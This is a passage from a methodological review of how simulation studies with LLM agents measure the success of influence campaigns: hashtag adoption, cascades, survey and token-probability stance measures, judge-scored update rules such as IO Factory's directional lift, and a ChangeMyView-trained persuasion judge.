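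The delay and the number of exposures before adoption can be measured only for agents that eventually use the hashtag, so both measures can look impressive even if most of the audience ignored the campaign. The conference version found no significant difference between the three settings on either measure, although its abstract describes adoption as faster in the more coordinated settings. This may refer to the curves of adopters over time, which can rise earlier if agents interact with the campaign earlier, even when the delay after that first interaction stays the same.

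Orlando and colleagues caution in the preprint that an agent that uses the hashtag does not necessarily endorse the campaign's objectives, and may only be taking part in the conversation around the campaign. This caveat applies to all their adoption figures. The experiment did not measure the agents' views, so it can't show how often agents used the hashtag without endorsing the campaign.

### Cascades and audience diversity

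A cascade is a campaign post and all the re-shares and comments that follow from it. Its size is the number of posts in it, including the first. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of responses from the first post, and its breadth is the largest number of posts at any one level. If three agents re-share a post and a fourth comments on one of those re-shares, the cascade has a size of 5, a depth of 2 and a breadth of 3.

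The average depth in the experiment was only about 0.5. A post has a depth of 0 if it gets no response and at least 1 if it gets any, so the average of 0.51 in Common Goal means that at least 49% of the campaign's posts drew no re-share or comment. Posts that did spread rarely passed through long chains of agents. Cascades in the more coordinated settings were deeper, wider and larger on average, as the paper says, but the average depths differed by at most 0.07.

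Campaign accounts also contribute to the cascades. In Common Goal, the average cascade contained 2.74 responses besides the first post. Audience agents gave each campaign post about 1.08 direct responses (0.75 re-shares and 0.33 comments). If both averages cover the same posts, most of the other 1.66 responses must have come from fellow campaign accounts, because such shallow cascades can contain few replies to replies. Audience re-shares per campaign post are a better sign of uptake than cascade size. They rose from 0.75 to 1.19 across the settings, although these figures too are identical in the three-run and ten-run versions.

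A cascade can also grow because of the network's structure or the agents' instructions. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) separates the effect of a post's content from that of the network's structure by spreading four posts through several types of network, each with 1,000 agents. The study ran 100 cascades for every combination of post, network and starting share of agents, which shows chance variation much better than three runs. But the study prompts each agent to act as a user who tries to maximise engagement, so a large cascade may reflect the model's prediction that a post will be popular, whether or not the post fits the agent's views.

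Audience diversity measures how evenly the responses to a campaign account are spread over audience agents. Orlando and colleagues calculate it as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality equal to the average absolute difference between all pairs of values, divided by twice their mean. Audience diversity is 1 when all agents give the same number of responses and approaches 0 when one agent in a large group gives all of them.

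Suppose four audience agents respond to a campaign account 20 times in total. If each agent responds five times, the Gini coefficient is 0 and the diversity score is 1. If one agent responds 17 times and the other three once each, the Gini coefficient is 0.6 and the diversity score is 0.4.

The score depends heavily on whether it includes agents that never responded. If the first account's four loyal followers belong to an audience of 40, and the other 36 agents count as zeros, its score drops from 1 to 0.1. The paper counts interactions from "unique organic agents", which suggests that it leaves out agents that never responded. If so, an account with two equally active followers would get the same score of 1 as an account with forty. Scores between 0.613 and 0.624 show that responses were about equally uneven in all three settings, but not how much of the audience responded.

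### The 500-agent extension

The conference version adds a larger simulation with 100 campaign accounts and 400 audience agents over 300 steps. Each agent had only a 4% chance of acting in each step, to save computation, so it acted 12 times on average. Average cascade size was 2.22 in Common Goal, 2.67 in Teammate Awareness and 2.71 in Collective Decision-Making. In the same order, average depth was 0.68, 0.78 and 0.78, and average breadth was 1.42, 1.59 and 1.62.

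Ballon writes that the researchers found "consistent results" at this scale, and the cascades and the coordination among campaign accounts did follow the same general pattern as in the smaller network. But the results table for the extension contains no adoption shares, delays, exposure counts or diversity scores, and does not show how much results varied between runs, so the extension provides no evidence that hashtag adoption also follows the same pattern in a larger network. Although the audience was larger, campaign accounts still made up a fifth of all agents.

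### Talking about a topic without adopting a claim

IO Factory, the large simulator by Olejnik and colleagues, leaves the campaign's own posts out of its agenda share entirely. In each step, agenda share is the fraction of measured audience posts that a judge model finds to contain the campaign's target topic.

In the campaign with two goals, audience agents wrote about trust in Russia nearly three times as often as about eating insects, with final agenda shares of 0.029 and 0.010. Directional lift, the movement in the agents' stance scores beyond the matched baseline, was almost the same for both, at 0.130 and 0.132. A researcher who used agenda share as a stand-in for stance would therefore have ranked the two topics wrongly. IO Factory calculates stance movement from the posts that an agent encounters, so an agent's score can change without the agent writing anything.

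The campaign to lower trust in public institutions had an agenda share of 0.426 and a lift of 0.336. Its agenda share was about 15 times that of the Russia topic, but its lift was only 2.6 times as large. Public institutions are a much broader topic than insect-eating, and people discuss them even without a campaign. Olejnik and colleagues did not record agenda share in their baseline runs, so we can't tell how much of the 0.426 the campaign caused. Because the judge checks only whether a post is on topic, a post defending public institutions counts the same as one attacking them.

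### Influence that leaves no quotation

An agent can also absorb a campaign's influence and pass it on without repeating its message. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, studied this with chains of three agents running on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents judged whether voters should recall a Taiwanese official from office, in 32 real cases from 2025. Each agent received Wikipedia background and posts from the officials' Facebook pages, and gave a stance on a seven-point scale, which the team rescaled to run from −1 to +1. It then passed its stance, its confidence and a short reason to the next agent.

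In the main condition, only the first agent also read ten real social media comments, most of them in favour of recall. Its stance shifted by +0.171 relative to matched chains without the comments, the second agent's by +0.105, and the third's by +0.078. The second and third agents never saw the comments, but the third agent's shift was still just under half of the first's. When all three agents could read the comments, the second and third agents shifted by 0.032 more on average.

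Most of the influence came from the written reason. Hsu and colleagues compared later agents' stances with what the same models concluded from the official evidence alone. The average difference was 0.097 when agents passed on everything, 0.067 when they passed on only the reason, and 0.021 when they passed on only the stance and confidence. The reason could itself reveal which side the agent favoured, so this result doesn't show that the arguments changed later agents' stances.

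Yet a judge model found that only 4.9% of the reasons restated a specific claim from the comments. The judge had to support each positive finding with a quotation from the reason. The agents behind the other 95.1% had still moved by +0.147. Their reasons were more negative in tone than those from the matched chains, which may reflect the comments' influence. A measure of narrative adoption would not have detected most of this shift.

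The judge excluded arguments that an agent could have found in the official evidence, even if the comments had drawn attention to them, so it may have missed some real borrowing. No human readers checked its decisions.

Whether the shift shrinks may also depend on the set-up. Each agent in Hsu and colleagues' chains heard from only one predecessor, had extensive evidence of its own, and was instructed to form its own judgment from that evidence. When the stance it received differed from the one it would have reached alone, it changed the received stance 42% of the time, usually towards its own reading. Audience agents on a simulated social network typically have a short persona and a feed, without such evidence. Influence might fade less there, or grow as agents hear the same view from several peers. Hsu and colleagues also tested only one political topic, with a single random seed.

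## Stance shift measured by asking the agents

Many researchers ask audience agents their stance directly, once before the campaign and again later, because counts of hashtags and re-shares don't show it.

### How a simulated survey works

To survey an agent, the software sends the language model one more request, containing some context, a question and instructions for answering it. The researcher then converts the reply into a number.

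Studies differ in what they include in the prompt when they ask for an agent's opinion, and so in what the model can base its answer on. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, provided only the persona and surveyed each agent before it had talked to any other. Buitrago López and colleagues added the posts that the agent had read so far. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, the prompt contains the persona, the posts the agent last engaged with, its previous answer and a new feed of up to five posts. Puelma Touzel and colleagues gave the Storhampton voters long-term memories, which the model condenses into a current opinion of each candidate. The instructions for this step tell the model to consider recent events and their effect on the voter's perception, which may itself encourage a change of opinion.

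Researchers can ask agents to make a choice, give a rating or say whether they agree with a statement. The prompt for the one-word vote poll in Storhampton states that the agent will vote and doesn't offer abstention as an option, so the poll may not detect that a campaign has put voters off both candidates.

Most researchers use closed questions, with a fixed set of answers. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Too Open for Opinion?*, examined 53 simulation studies from an earlier review and found that only 11 included any open text, and only 4 relied mainly on it. They argue for more open questions, because fixed options steer the model towards the researcher's categories and hide unexpected views. An open answer might reveal that an agent has turned against Bill because of a rumour about his health, while a 1-to-10 rating wouldn't show the reason. But someone has to turn the text into a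 number before comparing two readings, which adds a second source of error.

The software can record an agent's answer to a closed question in two ways. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software can sample a token from these probabilities and record the resulting text, or it can record the probabilities of the permitted answers directly.

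Suppose a campaign lowers an agent's probability of naming Bill from 55% to 45%. If the software samples one answer before the campaign and one after, the two answers will differ 50.5% of the time. Without any campaign, they would differ 49.5% of the time, so a single agent's answers are almost no evidence of the shift. Researchers often lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, and the same ten-point shift looks like a complete conversion from Bill to Bradley. A fall from 95% to 55%, four times as large, wouldn't show up. Researchers can measure both shifts accurately by reading the model's probabilities directly.

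When a researcher reads stance from a model's token probabilities, some of the probability may fall on words outside the permitted answers, and the researcher then has to rescale the rest. The researcher can instead ask the model to write percentages, but those are generated text rather than token probabilities. Buitrago López and colleagues write that the model "returns a probability distribution over answer options", which could describe either method.

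### Whether the answer stays in the agent's memory

A simulator can survey an agent without affecting the rest of the run by copying the agent's current state, asking the copy the question and then deleting the copy. Pollsters can't do this with human voters, who may remember the question. If the simulator adds the answer to the original agent's prompt, the survey can affect what the agent does later.

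*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* takes the second approach. The prompt repeats the agent's last answer, a voting likelihood from 0 to 4, in two places and tells the model to base the new answer on the agent's fixed political stance, such as "Slight center-left, rarely votes". Both features probably make answers change less and the campaign look weaker. But if an agent that usually answers 2 happens to answer 3 once, the prompt in its next session repeats the 3, and a chance fluctuation may look like a lasting shift.

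The final vote depends even more heavily on the earlier answers. On election day, the model is given the agent's persona, political stance and last reported likelihood, but no posts or campaign message, and has to answer 1 if the agent voted or 0 if it didn't. The campaign could therefore have affected the vote only through the last reported likelihood. The model is also instructed to consider the stated intention when deciding, so the agreement between intentions and votes shows mainly that the model follows this instruction. It gives little support to the study's conclusion that stated intentions are a reliable proxy for voting behaviour.

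A related problem is that repeated polling may affect the agents' answers. The Storhampton simulation polls its agents every half hour, or 48 times in a simulated day. Puelma Touzel and colleagues do not say whether the agents remember these polls. If they do, an agent might stick with the candidate it has already named dozens of times, or the questions might draw its attention to the election. A researcher could check by running the same simulation with a single poll at the end and comparing the final results.

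### Polls, rating scales and paired statements

Different instruments detect different kinds of movement, so a campaign can succeed on one and fail on another.

| Instrument | Answer | Movement it detects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote poll | Name of one candidate | Switches between candidates | Hides changes in the strength of support |
| Favourability poll | 1 to 10 for each candidate | Warmer or cooler views | Ratings of all candidates can rise together |
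| Voting likelihood | Whole number from 0 to 4 | Willingness to vote | Coarse, and unrelated to whom the agent supports |
| Paired statements | Agreement with a claim and with its negation | Movement on the claim, apart from a general tendency to agree | The model may misread the negation |
| Murcia belief vector | Five answers about one narrative | Average agreement | Its divergence score has no direction |

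In the Storhampton control run, Bradley lost his lead in the vote poll without falling behind, but Puelma Touzel and colleagues found that Bill overtook him in the favourability poll. In the run where every voter cared only about a stable job, both candidates' ratings rose during the day. A researcher who tracked only Bill's rating could have mistaken this general rise for growing support. The gap between the two ratings is a better measure because changes that affect both candidates equally cancel out.

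*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* uses a 0-to-4 item to measure whether an agent will vote, regardless of which candidate it prefers. The study compared a control condition with two messages. The informational message was a banner urging people to vote, and the social message added a count of likely voters and the names of up to six followed users who planned to vote. Turnout was 5.6 percentage points higher when every agent received the social message than when none did. The difference for the informational message was 1.2 points.

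The social message's effect on stated likelihood, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, grew from about 1.5 points early on to about 4 points by the last round before the election. One step on the original scale equals 25 of these points, so an average shift of 4 points is equivalent to about one agent in six moving up one step. The last reading covers only the agents active at that stage, between 3,719 and 3,898 out of 19,785. Agents set the time of their next session themselves, apart from a random adjustment, so the survey could over-represent agents that find the platform engaging.

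Paired statements address a problem that all single-statement questions share. A model may become more inclined to agree with anything as its prompt fills up with enthusiastic posts. To detect this, the researcher asks about a claim and its negation, for example "Bill would be a good mayor" and "Bill would not be a good mayor". If *a* is the agreement with the claim and *b* the agreement with the negation, both from 0 to 1, then

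stance = (*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2

and

tendency to agree = *a* + *b* − 1.

Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4 before the campaign, so the stance is 0.6 and the tendency to agree is 0. After the campaign, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6. The stance is still 0.6, but the tendency to agree has risen to 0.4. A survey with only the first statement would have shown a stance shift of 0.2.

Questionnaires for people use the same idea when they include items worded in the opposite direction, as the Security Behavior Intentions Scale does. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave its 16 items to agents in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* and reversed the scores of the oppositely worded ones before averaging. This correction works only if the model handles negation properly, so it helps to test the pairs first on agents whose personas state a clear position.

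### The Murcia belief vector

Buitrago López and colleagues ask the agents five questions about the narrative that the campaign promotes or attacks. Two use a five-point scale for whether the narrative is true or false, and three are yes/no or true/false questions. For each question, the model returns a probability for every possible answer. The software assigns each answer a value (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on the five-point scale, 1 and 0 for the others) and averages the values, weighted by probability. The five averages, each between 0 and 1, make up the agent's belief vector.

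Averaging loses some information. An agent that is certain to choose the midpoint of the scale gets the same score, 0.5, as an agent split evenly between complete belief and complete disbelief. But the vector shows small changes that a single sampled answer would miss.

The software takes one vector before exposure, *P*, and four more when 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the run is complete. It normalises the vectors and measures how far each later vector, *Q*, is from *P* with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The usual formula is

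JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ), where *m*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ) / 2.

The sums run over the components of the vectors. The divergence is 0 when the two vectors are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. The formula is meant for probability distributions, such as the shares of voters who support each of five parties, which add up to 1. The five numbers in a belief vector are five readings of the same opinion rather than shares, and they can add up to anything between 0 and 5.

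Dividing each number by the total is the usual way to make the numbers add up to 1. Buitrago López and colleagues don't specify their method, so the examples below assume this one. The examples also assume that a high number indicates belief in the narrative on all five questions.

Suppose an agent strongly believes the narrative and scores 0.8 on all five questions. The total is 4, so each normalised component is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. The campaign then convinces the agent that the narrative is false, and all five scores fall to 0.2. The total is now 1, so each component is still 0.2 / 1 = 0.2. The two normalised vectors are identical, so the divergence is zero even though the agent has changed its mind.

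In the second case, the agent's overall view stays the same, but one answer rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and another falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The total is still 4, and the normalised vector becomes (0.225, 0.175, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The divergence is about 0.0011, higher than for the agent that changed its mind.

| Scores before | Scores after | Change in average | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on all five | 0.2 on all five | −0.6 | 0 |
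| 0.8 on all five | 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0.0011 |
| 0.8 on all five | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.0195 |

Any random change in the proportions between the five answers produces a positive divergence. Because divergence is never negative, averaging over many agents doesn't cancel this noise out. Subtracting the divergence of a matched baseline only partly corrects for it, because the same noise produces more divergence in agents that believe the narrative less. The last row of the table adds the same random change of 0.1 to an agent whose scores have fallen to around 0.2, and the divergence is 17 times as large as in the second row. A campaign that lowers belief can therefore raise the divergence just by increasing the effect of noise.

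If a high number meant belief on three questions and disbelief on the other two, the complete change of mind in the first row would instead give a divergence of about 0.27. The score therefore depends on which end of each question's scale means belief, which has nothing to do with how persuasive the campaign was.

Divergence also doesn't show the direction of a shift. Swapping *P* and *Q* gives the same value, so an agent that moves towards the campaign's goal can score the same as one that moves away from it. It would be better to apply the formula to the answer probabilities for each question separately, since these do add up to 1, but the score would still have no direction. If the probability of "yes" on a yes/no question falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the divergence is about 0.28, the same as if it rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

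Buitrago López and colleagues also plot the mean belief value at every checkpoint, which does show direction. Their findings about rising and falling agreement can be read from those curves, and they print no divergence values, so the problem with the divergence score doesn't undermine these findings. It would matter in a new study that used the score as its main outcome. The directional lift in mean belief would be a simpler measure.

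### A changed view or a changed prompt

Buitrago López and colleagues take the first belief vector before the agent has read any posts. At the last checkpoint, the prompt contains the persona and the posts the agent read during the run. The difference between the two vectors is the effect of adding those posts to the prompt.

The model might change its answer because the arguments persuade it, or because it predicts that they would persuade the person it is simulating. It might also repeat the most common opinion in the text, or infer from the posts which answer the researcher wants. In the last two cases the model is following cues in its context, and the shift may disappear once the posts are removed.

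The turnout simulation in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* puts the campaign message even closer to the question. The banner appears directly above the survey, and the social version ends with "Will you?" just before the agent rates its likelihood of voting. This design follows the Facebook experiment that the study replicates, but it means every rating in the treated group includes the immediate effect of the message. The study attributes the growth of the social message's effect over time to influence spreading through the network. Feeding agents their earlier answers could also contribute, since each new message then adds to a starting point that already includes the effects of previous ones.

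The model behind an agent stays the same throughout a run, so any lasting change in the agent must be in the text that the simulator keeps for it, such as its memories, its own posts or a stored opinion. A researcher can test for such a change by asking the agent for its stance again under different conditions.

Context-free re-asking removes the campaign's posts from the prompt and leaves only the persona and whatever the simulator normally carries over. Delayed re-asking repeats the question after the agent has spent several steps reading about other things. Suppose an agent's agreement with a claim is 0.40 before the campaign, 0.65 with the campaign's posts in the prompt, and 0.45 a simulated day later without them. Agreement first rises by 0.25, but only 0.05 of that rise lasts. Asking again with the campaign's posts replaced by an equal number of posts about gardening would show how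 much of the 0.25 comes from the longer prompt.

The interpretation depends on the agent's memory. If the simulator keeps nothing between calls, the answer will return to its starting point once the posts are gone, apart from random variation. That result comes from the simulator's design and doesn't measure how persuasive the campaign was. If the agent has a memory, the researcher should report what it contained when the agent answered. A stored summary that reads "now supports Bill" makes the change last because it acts as an instruction, much like the likelihood score in the election-day prompt.

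### Whether stated beliefs predict behaviour

A stance shift would matter more if agents acted on their new stance. Three studies have compared what agents report with what they do, but each defines consistency differently.

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, July 2025) used the Trust Game, an economics experiment with two players. The first player receives $10 and decides how much to send to the second. That amount is tripled, and the second player decides how much to return. Sending more shows more trust.

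The team first asked a model how personal attributes such as age or education affect trust, and had it rank the groups within each attribute. The same model then played the first player as 50 personas. For each attribute, the team compared the predicted ranking with the ranking by money actually sent, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The table shows the median over nine attributes.

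| Question put to the model | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank groups by trust, without mentioning the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Rank groups by trust, with the rules of the game | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Estimate the dollars sent, with the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Explaining the game didn't make the predictions more accurate, and the median fell by half for two of the three models. Asking for dollar amounts also led the models to exaggerate how much personal attributes matter. For openness to experience, their estimates of the share of variation in transfers explained were off by 54 to 56 percentage points. The correlations are rough because dividing 50 personas into groups leaves few in each, and an attribute with two groups can only have a correlation of 1 or −1.

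These questions are about groups of people, not the agent's own stance. A second experiment came closer by having each agent predict how much it would send over several rounds to a partner who always returned $1, $3 or $5 (or all the money available, if that was less). The predictions became less accurate the further ahead the agent had to predict, for every combination of model and partner except two of the three with Llama 3.1 8B.

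Mannekote and colleagues also tried putting the model's stated beliefs into the prompt before it played. The correlation between belief and behaviour rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma. Feeding back an earlier answer, as the election-day prompt does, can therefore produce consistency that wasn't there before. When the team inserted slightly altered beliefs instead, the correlations between those beliefs and the agents' behaviour were only 0.30, −0.14 and 0.08 for the same three models. This is a warning for campaign studies, because a campaign also tries to change agents' beliefs.

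The September 2025 study by Mooney and colleagues tested whether agents' survey answers predict how their conversations go. They created agents with different demographic profiles and asked each one, in isolation, for its opinion on one of nine topics, from taxes to Coca-Cola versus Pepsi. They also used nine yes/no questions to measure how open each agent was to changing its mind. The agents then talked in pairs, and a judge model scored how much they agreed at the end, from 1 to 5. The revised version of the study covers nine open models with 0.6 billion to 12 billion parameters.

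The broad patterns were often as expected. For Gemma-3-12B, average agreement fell from 3.76 between agents with the same opinion to 1.90 between agents at opposite ends of the scale. Five of the nine models passed this test, and seven passed a similar one for openness. The more detailed tests went much worse:

- Telling both agents to take a firm stance should make opposed agents agree less. One model passed.
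- Two agents that share a dislike should agree as much as two that share a liking. No model passed. With Gemma-3-12B, the averages were 2.6 and 4.8.
- Agents with the same opinion should agree equally on contentious and harmless topics. No model passed.
- Opposed agents that are least open to persuasion should agree the least. One model passed. With Gemma-3-12B, these agents agreed the most.

Some of these failures might come from the judge. Two agents that both criticise taxes agree with each other, but a judge could mistake their criticism for disagreement. The models are also small, and larger ones may be more consistent. Still, the results show why a correlation across a whole population isn't enough. Survey answers can predict the general trend in a simulation but be wrong about the agents that matter most in a campaign study, such as committed opponents.

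In a February 2026 study, Li and colleagues converted 15 human studies on online security and privacy into 30 tests and ran them on 12 models to see whether simulated populations match the human results. Four tests cover attitudes, 11 cover behaviour, and 15 cover relationships, such as whether more worried people also see more risk. Each test gives a score from 0 to 100. The study doesn't compare an individual agent's answers with that agent's actions.

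The models' overall averages ranged from 50 to 64. Attitude tests averaged 65.9 and behaviour tests 56.1, so the agents scored higher at answering questionnaires like people than at acting like them, but the gap is hard to interpret because each type of test has its own scoring formula. On a behaviour test, a simulation scores 50 if the experimental change has no effect. The median behaviour score was 51.5, which corresponds to the expected behaviour being only about 15% more common in one condition than in the other. The persona format with the best attitude scores did not have the best behaviour scores, so improving an agent's survey answers doesn't necessarily improve its behaviour.

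An agent that always did what it said would also be unrealistic, since people who worry about privacy, for example, often give their data away. Li and colleagues treat attitudes, behaviour and the relationship between them as separate things to reproduce.

Researchers can check whether agents' stated support matches their behavior by giving audience agents an action that costs money, such as donating to either candidate from a small budget, and leaving earlier survey answers out of the prompt. They should then compare changes in stated support with changes in donations. Comparing the levels would be misleading, because an agent with a lifelong conservative persona will both say it supports the conservative candidate and donate to him, even if the campaign has no effect.

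## Stance shift computed by judge models and update rules

Researchers can score agents' posts instead of surveying the agents, or they can store each agent's stance as a number and write a rule that changes the number whenever the agent sees a post. In the second method, the rule determines whether the stance changes, and the model that plays the agent has no role in it.

### Scoring what agents write

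Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, simulated networks of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines or gun control. They used text embeddings to compare each post with two reference texts, one stating a claim and the other denying it. The score was

stance = similarity to the supporting text − similarity to the opposing text.

A post with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the supporting text and 0.2 to the opposing text has a stance of 0.5. Opposing posts can be rated as similar just because they share a topic, so the team used an embedding model designed to distinguish stances.

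To check the scores against human judgment, members of the team used a five-point scale to rate 100 posts by Llama 3.1 agents on whether human activities cause climate change. Their ratings correlated moderately with the scores. The scores were accurate for posts that strongly agreed with the claim but noisier for sceptical ones, so this method would work worst on the posts that a campaign for climate scepticism tries to produce. The check covers only one model and one topic, and the raters were not independent of the study.

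Probine and colleagues also reworded the reference texts. For Gemma 3 agents on gun control and Llama 3.1 agents on climate change, this mostly changed the scale of the scores and left the order of the posts much the same. For Qwen3 agents on vaccines, the scores from different wordings agreed less closely but still correlated strongly. The ranking of posts is therefore fairly robust to rewording, but the size of a shift is not, so a shift of 0.10 with one pair of reference texts might be 0.15 with another.

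Until an agent has posted, its stance is the score of its prompt, which states, for example, that the agent is "completely opposed" to the claim. The first change is therefore measured between a short declaration and a full argument, so the score could move even if the agent's position hasn't. Probine and colleagues acknowledge that their stance measure may contribute to the pull towards a shared opinion they found in their data.

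Text scores also can't distinguish an agent's view from its instructions. The software repeated each agent's assigned stance before every post, so a steady score may show only that the model followed its prompt.

### From exposure to score in IO Factory

IO Factory stores a score from 0 to 10 for each audience agent on each attitude the campaign targets. For trust in public institutions, the scale runs from seeing institutions as corrupt, incompetent or abusive to seeing them as competent, legitimate and fair.

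When an agent's encounter with a post meets the study's measurement criteria, the software creates an exposure record, and a judge model compares the post with the definition of the attitude. The judge returns four readings: whether the post is relevant, which side it supports, how persuasive it is and how confident the judge is. A fixed rule turns these readings into a change in the agent's score:

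change = persuasiveness × source trust × agent weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × judge confidence.

The judge model provides the values for persuasiveness, direction and confidence. Source trust is how much the agent trusts the post's source, and agent weight is how easily that agent's score moves. The repetition weight shrinks when the agent sees the same post again. The researchers set a constant update rate for each attitude. The software keeps the resulting score between 0 and 10.

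Suppose an agent reads a post attacking public institutions for the first time. With invented values for all seven inputs, the change is

0.6 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 × (−1) × 0.8 = −0.024.

An agent with a trust score of 5 would fall to 4.976.

The repetition weight is a decay factor raised to the number of earlier exposures to the same post, but it never falls below a set floor. The table shows ten exposures to this post, using invented values of 0.5 for the decay factor and 0.1 for the floor.

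| Exposure | Repetition weight | Change | Total change so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | −0.024 | −0.024 |
| 2nd | 0.5 | −0.012 | −0.036 |
| 3rd | 0.25 | −0.006 | −0.042 |
| 4th | 0.125 | −0.003 | −0.045 |
| 5th to 10th | 0.1 each | −0.0024 each | −0.059 |

Without the floor, the total could never go beyond −0.048, however often the agent saw the post. With it, every further exposure lowers the score by another 0.0024, so repetition alone could eventually bring it to 0. The rule counts repetition separately for each post. Ten differently worded posts making the same argument would lower the score by 0.24, four times as much as ten exposures to one post. A campaign can therefore avoid the penalty for repetition by rewriting its message, which language models do easily.

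### Lift in the thirteen matched pairs

Olejnik and colleagues measure success by directional lift:

lift = *q* × [(campaign end − campaign start) − (baseline end − baseline start)].

The four terms in brackets are average scores over all audience agents. The sign *q* is 1 if the campaign aims to raise the score and −1 if it aims to lower it, so a positive lift always means movement towards the campaign's goal. For example, if the goal is to lower trust, and trust falls from 5.00 to 4.50 with the campaign and to 4.84 without it, the lift is −1 × (−0.50 + 0.16) = 0.34.

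The table shows the results for the two designs, each with 13 matched pairs of runs and 10,000 audience agents per run. The paper uses "update rate" for both a setting in the rule and a result, the share of exposures that changed a score.

| Campaign goal | Lift on the 0–10 scale | Exposures evaluated | Share that changed a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | about 495,000 | 29.3% |
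| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | about 495,000 | 33.5% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | about 597,000 | 90.4% |

The lifts equal 1.3% to 3.4% of the scale. They are averages, so they don't show how many agents moved. A lift of 0.132 could mean that every agent moved 0.132 points, or that about one agent in 76 moved the full ten points and the rest didn't move.

All three lifts were statistically significant, with p below 0.001 after correction for testing three outcomes, which is strong evidence that the runs with a campaign differed from those without one. The uncorrected p-value is how often an average difference at least this large would appear if the "campaign" and "baseline" labels in each pair were swapped at random. Thirteen pairs allow 8,192 combinations of swaps, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8,192, or about 0.00024. To get below 0.001 after the correction,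 the campaign run must have moved further towards the goal than its baseline in all or nearly all of the pairs.

The average agent's score changed about 15 times for insect-eating, 17 times for Russia and 54 times for public institutions, where the changes were also larger on average. Yet the lift for public institutions was only about 2.5 times the lift for insect-eating, so some of the changes must have cancelled out or also occurred in the baseline.

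### What the rule decides in advance

The update rate multiplies every change in score. If Olejnik and colleagues had doubled it, the three lifts would have roughly doubled, except where scores hit the end of the scale or the new scores affected later behaviour. The p-values would have stayed about the same, because the baseline runs use the same rule. A significant result therefore shows that the campaign runs differ from the baseline runs, but not that the campaign would persuade anyone.

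The paper doesn't report the values of the update rate, the decay factor or the floor, so a reader can't tell how much of the 0.132 lift comes from these settings. Each attitude also has its own update rate, so the larger lift for public institutions could reflect a higher rate.

The direction of the result was also nearly certain. If campaign accounts write posts that support their goal, and the posts reach agents with some trust in the source, the rule moves those agents' scores towards the goal. The lift could be zero only if the posts didn't reach the audience, the judge rated them irrelevant or unconvincing, or the audience's own posts offset their effect. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether the simulated campaign can produce and deliver suitable posts, which is close to the paper's aim.

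It is unclear how much the audience's posts could counter the campaign. Olejnik and colleagues list posts "in the wrong direction" among those that may leave a score unchanged. If this means that, in the campaign to lower trust in public institutions, a post defending them couldn't raise trust, scores could fall but never rise. Comparison with the matched baseline would remove the fall that happens without a campaign, but opposing posts still couldn't undo the campaign's effect.

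The software generated the campaign's narratives from the same definitions of the target attitudes that the judge used to score posts. A manager agent directed the campaign accounts, received reports on how the scores were changing, and could revise its guidance. The paper names only one model for these runs, Gemma 4 31B, so the same model probably wrote the posts and judged how persuasive they were. A campaign could therefore raise its lift by writing posts that suit the judge, even if human readers would find them dull.

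Olejnik and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They describe their results as movement on a simulator scale under declared assumptions, and write that claims about the real world would need calibration and comparison with real observations. They also state that judge models are not ground truth. Using the same judge settings in both runs supports the comparison between them, but "it does not externally validate the judge". They recommend checking the judge against human annotations and don't claim that the results would hold with other models.

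TechLetters' *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation*, a newsletter post about the same experiments, makes bolder claims than the paper. It describes the comparison with the baseline as measuring "the effect produced by the operation". That is accurate for the simulated scores, but the post doesn't give the size of the shifts or the rule that produced them. It also describes the results of runs with up to 100,000 audience agents as consistent with the smaller runs, whereas the paper uses its 100,000-agent run only to show that the system works at that size.

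### A judge trained on recorded changes of mind

In the master's thesis *Influencing Belief in LLM-Based Agent Networks*, Burmester (2026) tried to base the size of each stance change on human data. The data come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta" and explains what changed.

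Burmester trained a judge on 46,846 of these discussion threads, 26% of which contained a delta. Given all the direct replies to a post, the judge estimates the probability that at least one of them would persuade the poster and divides it among the replies according to how convincing they are. Each reply's share is its persuasion weight.

In the simulator, PersuaRealSim, the judge applies the same method to the posts that an agent sees. Stance runs from −1 to 1, and each post changes it by

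change = scaling factor × persuasion weight × (author's stance − agent's stance).

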